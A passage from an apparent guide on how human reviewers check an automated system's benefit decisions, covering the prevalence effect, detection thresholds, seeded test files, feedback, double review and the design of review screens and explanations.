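Colleagues do not call or message the reviewer during a block unless something is urgent. The reviewer can take a break early, or combine two blocks if the work is going well. If the reviewer were watching a live feed, the office should instead have someone take over at fixed times, because the reviewer could not pause it.

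Some parts of this schedule have more evidence behind them than others:

| Part of the schedule | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Protected blocks | Mammogram readers kept up their detection in long sessions that they paced themselves | Applying this to benefit files, and starting with one hour |
| Breaks | Breaks can slow the fall in detection in laboratory tasks, and baggage screeners who chose their own did about as well as those with fixed ones | The ten-minute minimum |
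| Random order of files | Mammogram readers recalled more women early in a session | Using random order to share out the effect |
| Varied work | No direct evidence from these studies | The mix of tasks and the days for them |
| Discussion of cases | No direct evidence on when or how often | Holding it once a week, after reviewers have recorded their own decisions |
| No large batches before a deadline | Patent examiners and drug regulators finish many cases just before deadlines | Spreading the due dates and keeping an hour free |

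To prevent a rush on Friday, the office spreads due dates across the week and assigns each file at least three working days before it is due. If 30 files due on Friday are still unread at three o'clock that day, the reviewer tells the manager, who can move the deadline, find another reviewer or let the decisions go out with a record that nobody checked them. The reviewer should not be expected to approve all 30 in the last hour.

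## Keeping attention on errors that are rare

A reviewer who makes 25 careful checks a day sees about one wrong decision and 24 right ones. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It is separate from the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during a long watch. A well-timed break does not remove the cause of the prevalence effect, because errors are just as rare afterward.

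### From laboratory searches to breast screening

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures and varied how many of the pictures contained one. A 2007 experiment did the same with X-ray images of baggage. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how often radiologists missed the same cancers in ordinary clinical work and in a test where cancer was common. The radiologists' miss rates come from a trade-press report, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

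| What people searched | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered pictures | 7% (tools in half the pictures) | 30% (tools in 1%) |
| X-ray images of bags | 20% (weapons in half the bags) | 46% (weapons in 2%) |
| Mammograms | 12% (test with many cancers) | 30% (ordinary clinical work) |

Professional training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 people who had just finished their training. These screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

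The rarity of each kind of target matters too. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A benefit reviewer might likewise reliably spot miscounted back pay, which the office sees 20 times a day, but miss a merged record that turns up once in a thousand claims.

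People who rarely find a target also answer "nothing there" more quickly, so they might miss targets because they are rushing. Wolfe and Van Wert (2009), in *Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search Revealed by Varying Target Prevalence*, tested this by putting a target in 98% of the displays. People then made more false alarms but did not hurry when they reported a target, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. People also seem to change how much evidence they want before they answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. Both explanations could be true, since someone who rarely finds a target has a reason to want more evidence before reporting one and has little to hold their interest.

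### Why a careful reviewer can miss most errors

A higher threshold can be justified. Take the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, whose impression that something is wrong averages 0 for right decisions and 2 for wrong ones. To make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally, this reviewer should object only when a decision is more likely to be wrong than right.

In the benefit office, 4% of proposals are wrong, so there are 24 right ones for every wrong one. To offset this, the reviewer's impression has to be 24 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. With these two bell curves, an impression of strength x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a wrong decision. Setting this equal to 24 gives a threshold of about 2.59.

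At that threshold the reviewer catches only 28% of the wrong decisions. Over 1,000 proposals, they would miss about 29 errors and raise about five false alarms, for a total of 34 mistakes. At the middle threshold of 1, the same reviewer would miss about six errors but raise about 150 false alarms. A skilled, attentive and honest reviewer can therefore miss 72% of the errors because they are trying to be right as often as possible.

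The best threshold changes if a miss costs more than a false alarm. For a sensitivity of 2, the formula is:

- best threshold = 1 + ½ × ln[(right decisions ÷ wrong decisions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Share of errors caught | Errors caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 960) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.59 | 28% | 11 | 5 |
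| 5 times as much | 1.78 | 59% | 23 | 36 |
| 24 times as much | 1.00 | 84% | 34 | about 150 |

Reviewers cannot work out the right threshold from the file, so someone has to tell them what a miss costs. Suppose an objection sends the file to a colleague, whose second look costs the office 10 in staff time, and missing a wrong refusal costs the claimant 240 on average. A miss then costs 24 times as much as a false alarm. If reviewers treat the two as equally costly, their mistakes do as much damage as about 700 false alarms, compared with about 300 at the best threshold.

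The office can turn the ratio into an instruction. At 24 to 1, a reviewer should object whenever the chance that a decision is wrong is above 1 in 25. Reviewers given this instruction know they can send a refusal on for a second look without believing it is wrong. If objections took effect without that second look, false alarms would do far more harm, and the office would need a much lower ratio.

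There is some evidence that people respond to stakes as well as to rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones quickly and accurately. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. Telling reviewers about the consequences of a missed error should help, but probably not enough by itself.

### Checking less because the system is good

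As a system improves, its reviewers find errors less often. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each file and catches 70% of errors finds one about every seven hours when 4% of decisions are wrong. If the error rate falls to 1%, the same reviewer finds one about every 29 hours.

People seem to review decisions less carefully when the AI makes fewer errors. In an experiment from the early 2020s, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality, and those with the better AI put less effort into judging the applications themselves.

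Clinicians who draft documents with AI also report incomplete checking. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for discharge summaries, referral letters and similar texts. These users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the drafts line by line. Thirty-six of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety.

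Users who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of the drafts. The survey cannot show which came first, because people who check less also see fewer errors and so have less reason to distrust the tools. Worry alone did not ensure full checking, since 73% of users said factual errors concerned them. The 70% is self-reported, and people tend to overstate how conscientious they are, so the true share may be lower.

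### Remedies that failed in the laboratory

Several obvious remedies have done little to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have tried making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, but neither removed the effect. Filming people improved their detection in general, but they still did worse when targets were rare.

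One instruction did stop people from missing rare targets so often. Researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether one was present, and people often picked the real one. But this meant picking an item in every picture, including the great majority with no target. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, people went back to missing the rare ones. If a benefit office made reviewers name the most doubtful figure in every file, they could likewise pick out the back pay and still approve the refusal.

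### Seeded cases

An office can also make errors less rare by seeding the real cases with ones whose answers it already knows. Airport software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it gets a message that the threat was fake. Airports also record each screener's detection rate, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

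Becker and colleagues tested whether such cases help people find the real targets. Students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L, and 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer, they found more of the targets in the 250 ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, seeding raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

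Eye tracking showed that the students had looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers seeded most, and had not searched more thoroughly. In another version, all the seeded displays contained the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. An office that seeds only back-pay errors should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at catching merged records.

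False alarms did not increase in these experiments, but they were so uncommon, at around 2% or less in the first two, that the researchers could easily have missed a small rise. Earlier research had tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. Only bursts of target-rich displays with feedback improved detection, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they also raised false alarms.

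#### How often to seed

A few seeded cases a month will probably not change what reviewers expect to find. In experiments described by Carnegie Mellon University, people watched simulated surveillance video for two hours. They missed about 45% of the threats when there were two and 25% when there were 25, although most of the missed threats were as obvious as someone brandishing a knife. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, one display in four was seeded.

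An airport can use a high seeding rate because checking a bag takes seconds. Checking a benefit file takes 12 minutes, and every seeded file displaces a real one. The table shows the effect on a reviewer who checks 25 files a day and catches 70% of errors without seeding.

| Seeded files a day | Real files a day | Share of all files that contain an error | Detection rate needed to catch as many real errors as before |
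|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 4% | 70% |
| 1 | 24 | 8% | 73% |
| 2 | 23 | 12% | 76% |
| 6 | 19 | 27% | 92% |

Seeding at about the rate in the eye-tracking experiment would require a gain of 22 percentage points, and the students gained fewer than eight. Seeding one file a day is a more sensible start. It takes each reviewer an hour a week and nearly doubles the number of errors they see, and the same files can later be used to measure how many errors they catch.

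#### What seeding does to trust

Reviewers have to take the seeded cases seriously. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the fake-threat images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The problem affected 65% of the images where the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

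Screeners who learn to recognise fake threats may end up looking for signs of bad image editing instead of weapons. Screeners at one airport caught 88% of the fake threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. A benefit office that uses files with planted errors can make them more convincing by copying errors the system really made and changing the names and dates.

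The office also needs to stop seeded files from having effects outside the exercise. A conscientious reviewer may try to telephone the employer of a claimant who does not exist. The software should therefore show that a file is seeded as soon as the reviewer tries to contact someone or records a decision, and it should never send a letter about a seeded file. Managers should tell reviewers beforehand that seeding happens and how they will use the results, because a reviewer who discovers secret test files by accident has good reason to think that the office is trying to catch them out.

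### Balanced feedback and answers in percentages

Reviewers judge how common errors are partly from the cases on which they receive feedback. An office can choose those cases, even though it cannot control how often the system is wrong. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 people who judged whether white blood cells were cancerous on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images.

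Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. For the other third, people saw the correct answer after each response. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some people and 50% for others. Half of the groups answered yes or no, while the others gave the probability that the cell was cancerous.

When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and gave false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% were, they missed fewer and gave more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much closer in number. Balanced feedback seems mainly to lower people's threshold for calling a cell cancerous. It suits an office where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but would do harm where the two are equally bad.

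The probabilities were most useful after Epping and colleagues had corrected them twice, first for each person and then for the group. Both times they used the feedback images, whose answers they knew, to fit a formula:

- ln[corrected ÷ (1 − corrected)] = α × ln[original ÷ (1 − original)] + β

β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α spreads them out or pulls them together. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.5, an answer of 30% becomes 66%, and the image counts as cancerous instead of healthy.

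When only 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, correcting each person's answers raised individual misses to around 60%. Epping and colleagues suspect that each person had seen too few feedback images for a stable correction. The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image, but these averages were far too low. Of the images that the group rated about 29–43% likely to be cancerous, roughly 75% were. Correcting the group averages cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Combining nine yes-or-no answers without any correction gave a miss rate of 28%. The study did not test the group correction without the individual one.

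Having nine people read every file would take 108 minutes of staff time per file at the careful pace, so no benefit office will do it. An office can instead ask each reviewer how likely a decision is to be wrong, and pool the answers from all its reviewers on files with known outcomes. If half of the decisions rated 20% likely to be wrong turn out to be wrong, reviewers are underestimating the chance of error, and the office can send every file rated 20% for a second look without asking reviewers to feel more certain. Judging the blood-cell images took no special knowledge of rules or documents, so the office would have to test whether its reviewers' percentages are as informative as the ones given for those images.

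### The mix of cases that a system refers

Some systems decide most cases alone and refer the difficult ones to a person, so the reviewer sees a different mix of cases from the system. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of choosing which cases to refer in *Too Much of the Same*. In the chest X-ray data, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred a tenth of all cases, they included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If 32 of 1,000 scans showed a collapsed lung, the reviewer would see 100 scans, and 12 to 15 of them would show one.

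That should help against the prevalence effect, since the rare condition is now four or five times as common. But Pesenti and colleagues also found that a lopsided mix can cause the opposite mistake, where people do worse on whatever is common. They had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up a tenth of the pictures, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up nine-tenths.

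Pesenti and colleagues think this resembles how students in a multiple-choice exam grow uneasy when the answer is "B" five times in a row and change a correct answer. After a long run of identical answers, people who had a lopsided mix were more likely to switch wrongly. The analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative.

A difference between the galaxy experiment and the blood-cell study may explain their opposite results. In the galaxy experiment, nobody told participants what mix to expect or gave them feedback, so they may have assumed that the two types were about equally common. People who know that targets are rare, or learn it from feedback, require more evidence before they report one, while people who wrongly expect an even mix may report targets that are not there. In both cases, an office can help by telling reviewers how often the decisions in their queue are wrong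 and updating them when the referral rule changes.

At the benefit office, 40% of the 50 daily back-pay cases are wrong, compared with about 2% of the other cases. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who wants to make the fewest mistakes would catch 79% of the errors in the back-pay queue and only 18% in the other queue. Using a single threshold for both would produce more mistakes overall. But if the errors in the other queue include wrong refusals that leave people unable to pay their rent, the reviewer also needs to be told how harmful a miss there is. Otherwise, the low error rate will seem a good reason to let those errors through.

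### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers work independently, each catches 70% of errors, and either can object to a decision. Both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. False alarms also increase. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of correct decisions, at least one of them will object to almost 10%.

Real reviewers are less independent than this, even if neither sees the other's answer, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer catches 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, and half of the errors are hard. Each still catches 70% overall, but the pair catches about 85%. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports evidence of such overlap. When people searched the same displays twice, they missed the target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses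 were independent.

Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case, so an office should not assume that seeding can replace a second reviewer.

A second review also takes time from other files. With 2,400 minutes a day, the office can have one person check each of 200 random files and catch between five and six of the eight errors in them. If two people check each file, the office covers 100 files, which contain four errors, and catches at most about 3.6. Unless the office has hours to spare, it does better to keep second reviews for decisions where a miss would be especially serious, or for files the first reviewer had doubts about.

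The rule for combining people's answers matters as much as the number of people. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which only 10% of the blood cells were cancerous. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven people missed more.

If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it, so a majority vote strengthens whatever most people tend to do. When targets are rare, everyone becomes reluctant to report them, and a majority vote then misses them more often than one person would.

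The effect is much larger for the benefit reviewer who catches 28% of errors while trying to make the fewest mistakes. Seven such reviewers, working independently and deciding by majority, would catch only about 10%. Two of them would catch 48% if a single objection sent the file for a closer look.

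## Designing the review screen

A benefit reviewer sees most cases only through a screen, so the screen's layout affects which errors they can find. The reviewer opens a file, reads some evidence, sees the system's proposal and the reason for it, and then agrees or objects. The office has a design choice at each step.

### Evidence from outside the system

Suppose the screen opens with a summary written by a language model. For the hotel worker, it gives March earnings of 1,520 and a limit of 1,400. The refusal follows from those figures, so a reviewer who checks it against them will find no error. But the summary and the refusal both depend on how the system treated the payslip, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. All 20 of the day's back-pay errors would seem consistent in the same way, so a reviewer who read only the summaries could catch at most the other 20 wrong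 decisions, however carefully they read.

The reviewer therefore needs to be able to open the payslips themselves, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could open the original records.

If the system also chooses which documents to display, it may leave out one it could not read. The office can set a fixed list for each benefit, such as the last four payslips and a bank statement, and show only the titles of everything else in the file, since the European Data Protection Supervisor warns against giving operators too much information at once. A summary can still help as an index, with each figure linked to the page it came from.

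Highlighting comes from the system, as the decision does, but it looks like evidence. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) had 214 university teachers in China mark the same student paper out of 100. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented AI detector, which put the paper's "AI content" at 7% or 87%. Half of the teachers also saw four sentences in red, with wording that suggested checking them. The sentences were conventional but contained no obvious errors.

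| Detector's figure | Average mark without highlighting | Average mark with four sentences in red |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Some of the drop may have been reasonable, since a teacher who believes a machine wrote a paper has grounds to mark it down for originality. But the teachers also rated the paper's logical structure lower, even though the structure was the same whoever wrote the paper. The rating was 2.9 out of 7 with the high figure and red sentences, compared with 4.5 with neither.

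The highlighting made a significant difference to the mark only when the percentage was high. Du and colleagues suggest that the high percentage made teachers suspicious and the red sentences then seemed to confirm their suspicion. A benefit reviewer who sees "high fraud risk" above a bank statement with three ordinary payments in red could likewise become suspicious and take the payments as confirmation.

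The experiment used one paper and two extreme percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had used such detectors before, so the effect may be smaller in practice. All the teachers saw the report before they read the paper, so the study cannot show whether reading the paper first would have made their marking more consistent.

### Judging first

Judging first means that a reviewer records their own decision before seeing the system's answer. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people think about a case before they can accept a machine's advice.

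In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 people online, showed them photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

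When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the explanation immediately. They followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the other group. But people with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm. Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that it also led people to reject some good advice.

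The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a screen that makes reviewers judge first over one that imposes a delay. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. An office that chose its screen by reviewers' preferences might therefore get one that protects them less well.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, using an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. The participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave an answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. The others saw the AI's answer before they heard the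 recording. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. Its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% for the next three sets of ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not prevent this drop. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

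The initial answers of the physicians who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still hear an abnormal heart. With only two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong contradicts physicians only when they are right. In the last block, these physicians must therefore have abandoned correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Their confidence in their initial answers had also fallen, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

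The gap between the two groups in the last block has a standard error of about seven percentage points, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The apparent harm from judging first may therefore be due to chance. The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, and the last block combined two faults, so the study cannot separate their effects. The physicians also had no patient to examine or vital signs to consult, and only about a tenth worked in cardiology. A real malfunction might be harder to notice, because accuracy could fall slowly or come and go.

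### Why the results conflict

The two experiments' results may differ partly because the AI's errors were easier to check in one than in the other. Buçinca and colleagues' AI failed to recognise an ingredient that people could see in the photograph. A physician who thinks they heard a murmur can replay the recording but has nothing else to check it against. If so, judging first should work better for a benefit claim that can be checked against a payslip than for one that depends on whether the claimant seems honest. Nobody has tested this directly.

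Other studies also conflict. *Who Goes First?* (2022), on clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong advice when they decided before seeing it, but mentions earlier experiments in which the order made little or no difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

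Judging first can also make people reject good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who decide first are less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds that a person would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of changing their answer would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

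In the randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they used an AI for a first opinion and 82% when they used it for a second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who used it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who followed it early were usually following good advice. The trial is a weaker guide for reviewers, whose job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong.

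An office should therefore not count on judging first to catch more errors, but it may still be worth doing to preserve skill. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that assessing cases independently could help physicians keep their diagnostic ability, although their experiment was far too short to test this. A benefit reviewer who works out a claimant's earnings before seeing the system's figure applies the rules on every file instead of only on the ten practice claims a week. Judging first also leaves a record of unaided performance, so the office can see whether a reviewer who gave a wrong approval missed the error or spotted it and then deferred to the system.

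The extra time need not be large. A careful check already takes 12 minutes, about as long as deciding a claim from the file alone. The screen can prompt the reviewer for only a provisional decision and the figures that decide the case, such as monthly earnings. If the reviewer then changes a figure to match the system's, the screen can prompt them to name the document or rule that persuaded them. This might have helped the physicians who abandoned correct answers, but no study has tested it.

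### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Experiments from around 2020 gave little support to designers' earlier hope that people would notice a system's bad reasoning if the system explained its answers.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as they were gave them a recommendation and a confidence score, and for some people, an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the recommendation and score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Even explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

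Professionals can be misled in the same way. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. On a scale where 1 meant always making the experts' best choice, the clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.298 with a wrong recommendation and no explanation. When the wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, they averaged 0.262.

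Only this last group of answers was significantly worse than the clinicians' unaided choices, and the study did not establish that this kind of explanation was worse than none. The explanation probably failed to help because the four facts were true of the patient and the mistake was in the step from those facts to the drug. A clinician who checked the facts would have found nothing wrong.

Explanations worked better in the mazes used in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

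In small and medium-sized mazes, people followed wrong answers about as often whether or not the AI showed its path. In the largest mazes, where tracing a drawn path by eye takes much less time than solving the maze, seeing the path made people less likely to follow wrong answers. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), checking was harder and the explanation helped less. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so an explanation reduces errors only if it makes checking much easier.

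*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. A list of the factors that influenced a system usually doesn't let them do that. Even a path drawn through a maze can't always show whether the suggested exit is right. If the path crosses a wall, that route fails, but another might still lead to the same exit.

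A designer can test any explanation by asking whether it would look different if the decision were wrong. "Refused because earnings exceed the limit" would look the same whether or not the system had counted the back pay correctly. "1,180 ordinary pay + 340 back pay = 1,520, all counted in March" shows the mistake to anyone who knows the rule. No explanation of this kind will reveal a letter the system never read, so the reviewer still needs the full list of documents.

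More recent work mostly supports this distinction. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy.

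Explanations help more when they point to evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that explanations referring to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people followed fewer wrong answers from a language model when it listed its sources. However, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that research on the subject has mainly used multiple-choice questions, which are simpler than most files.

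Most explanations cover only the answer the system chose. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes both these explanations and cognitive forcing for telling the reviewer nothing about the alternatives. The benefit screen could list the evidence for granting the claim beside the evidence for refusing it. In the experiments with reviews and test questions, people agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers when they also saw the case for its second choice. Their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

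### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90% of the answers rated 90% are correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern AI models are often poorly calibrated and can give very high confidence scores to wrong answers.

A calibrated score can still be useless to a reviewer. In the benefit office, 96% of proposals are right, so a system that displayed "96%" on every file would be perfectly calibrated. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the score which 4% to question, and would see the same reassuring figure on back-pay cases.

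A more useful figure, which the office can calculate from its own records, is how often the system has recently been right on cases of the same kind. The screen would show 60% for a back-pay file and about 98% for most others. These rates should come from cases that reviewers have checked against the documents, not from the system's own scores. The screen should show the figure only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision. Otherwise it may influence reviewers as the detector's percentage influenced the teachers, and the 98% would discourage them from looking carefully at the other files, which contain half the errors.

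### The effort of agreeing and objecting

In the experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. Many review screens probably also make corrections take extra effort. According to the EDPS, many systems favour automatic operation over manual input, and even the colour in which a decision is shown can lead an operator to accept it too quickly.

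The number of clicks is only part of the effort of overriding a decision. If an override takes 20 minutes longer than agreeing, reviewers will override only when they are fairly sure the decision is wrong, even if the office has told them to do so whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 25. Acting on 25 such suspicions would add more than eight hours of work and might catch one error, and few reviewers with a daily caseload would do that.

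Pressing a button to send the file to a colleague for a second look, and writing one line about the doubt, might take a minute. The 25 suspicions would then take the reviewer 25 minutes, although colleagues would also have to spend time on the files. The screen can show the longer form only when the reviewer wants to change a decision outright, and can fill in the names, dates and figures it already has.

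The office can also make agreeing take slightly more effort. No button should be selected in advance, and pressing the Enter key should not approve a file. The office could also require a reviewer who agrees to select the document that supports the decision, as one who objects does. At 20 seconds a file, this would take about eight minutes a day. An "Are you sure?" pop-up would take less time, but reviewers will probably learn to dismiss it without reading it, as an engineer might dismiss constant approval requests from AI agents.

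Colleagues should be able to see quickly what the doubt is about, but the screen should not let reviewers approve files in batches. Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors approved refusals that way.

### What happens after an override

Reviewers who never learn what happened to their corrections have little reason to keep making them. Faas and colleagues tried to improve this for the eight statistics tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. They changed the tutors' screen after about two months, and the tutors used the new one for about three weeks.

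One of the most successful changes was a filter that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length. Seven of the eight tutors valued the control it gave them, although they still found the work repetitive. Tutors also liked a page where they could share conversations and comment on them, which some already did through private channels. An inbox with comments on their feedback helped too, but the tutor who discussed it wanted comments more often.

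The other changes had less effect. Few tutors said much about a button that saved conversations for later, though one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. Tutors could also write to a student directly, but the student could not reply. Some used these messages to correct particular mistakes because they could at least see where the correction went.

The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, telling it to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints. Seven of the eight tutors came to rate their ability to master the task more highly, but in the final workshop all eight still questioned whether their corrections mattered.

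The tutors had reason to doubt it. The assistant changed only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. The tutors had also never received a common standard for good answers, and one noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that a screen can show people where they disagree, but somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave and make sure that corrections reach it.

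The study measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Some of what they liked could lead reviewers to miss more errors. For example, a benefit reviewer who can filter files by length may avoid the long, contradictory ones. The office can let reviewers choose the order of the day's 25 files without letting them skip any.

The benefit office needs someone to tell reviewers what their corrections achieve. If its eight reviewers check all 50 back-pay cases and 150 others each day, they catch about 80 errors a week, about 70 of them involving back pay. An analyst can group the corrections by cause and answer those 70 in one message, saying whether the developer has accepted the fault and when the corrected rule will take effect. If the developer disagrees, the analyst should explain why, because the reviewers may have misunderstood the rule. Each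 reviewer should also see whether a colleague upheld their objection and whether the claimant has been paid.

### One screen, before and after

The office redesigns its screen using these ideas. The table follows the hotel worker's refusal from the moment a reviewer opens the file.

| Step | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | "REFUSE" in red, above a summary that gives March earnings as 1,520 | Payslips from December to March, the bank statement and a list of all other documents |
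| Before the system's answer | Nothing to fill in | Boxes for March earnings and a provisional decision |
| The system's reason | "Earnings exceed the limit" | "1,180 ordinary pay + 340 back pay = 1,520, all counted in March", with links to the payslip and the rule |
| Confidence | "96%" | "60% of recent proposals involving back pay were right" |
| Responding | "Approve" already selected, with the override form hidden in a menu | "Agree", "Second look" and "Change" in the same size and colour, with none selected |
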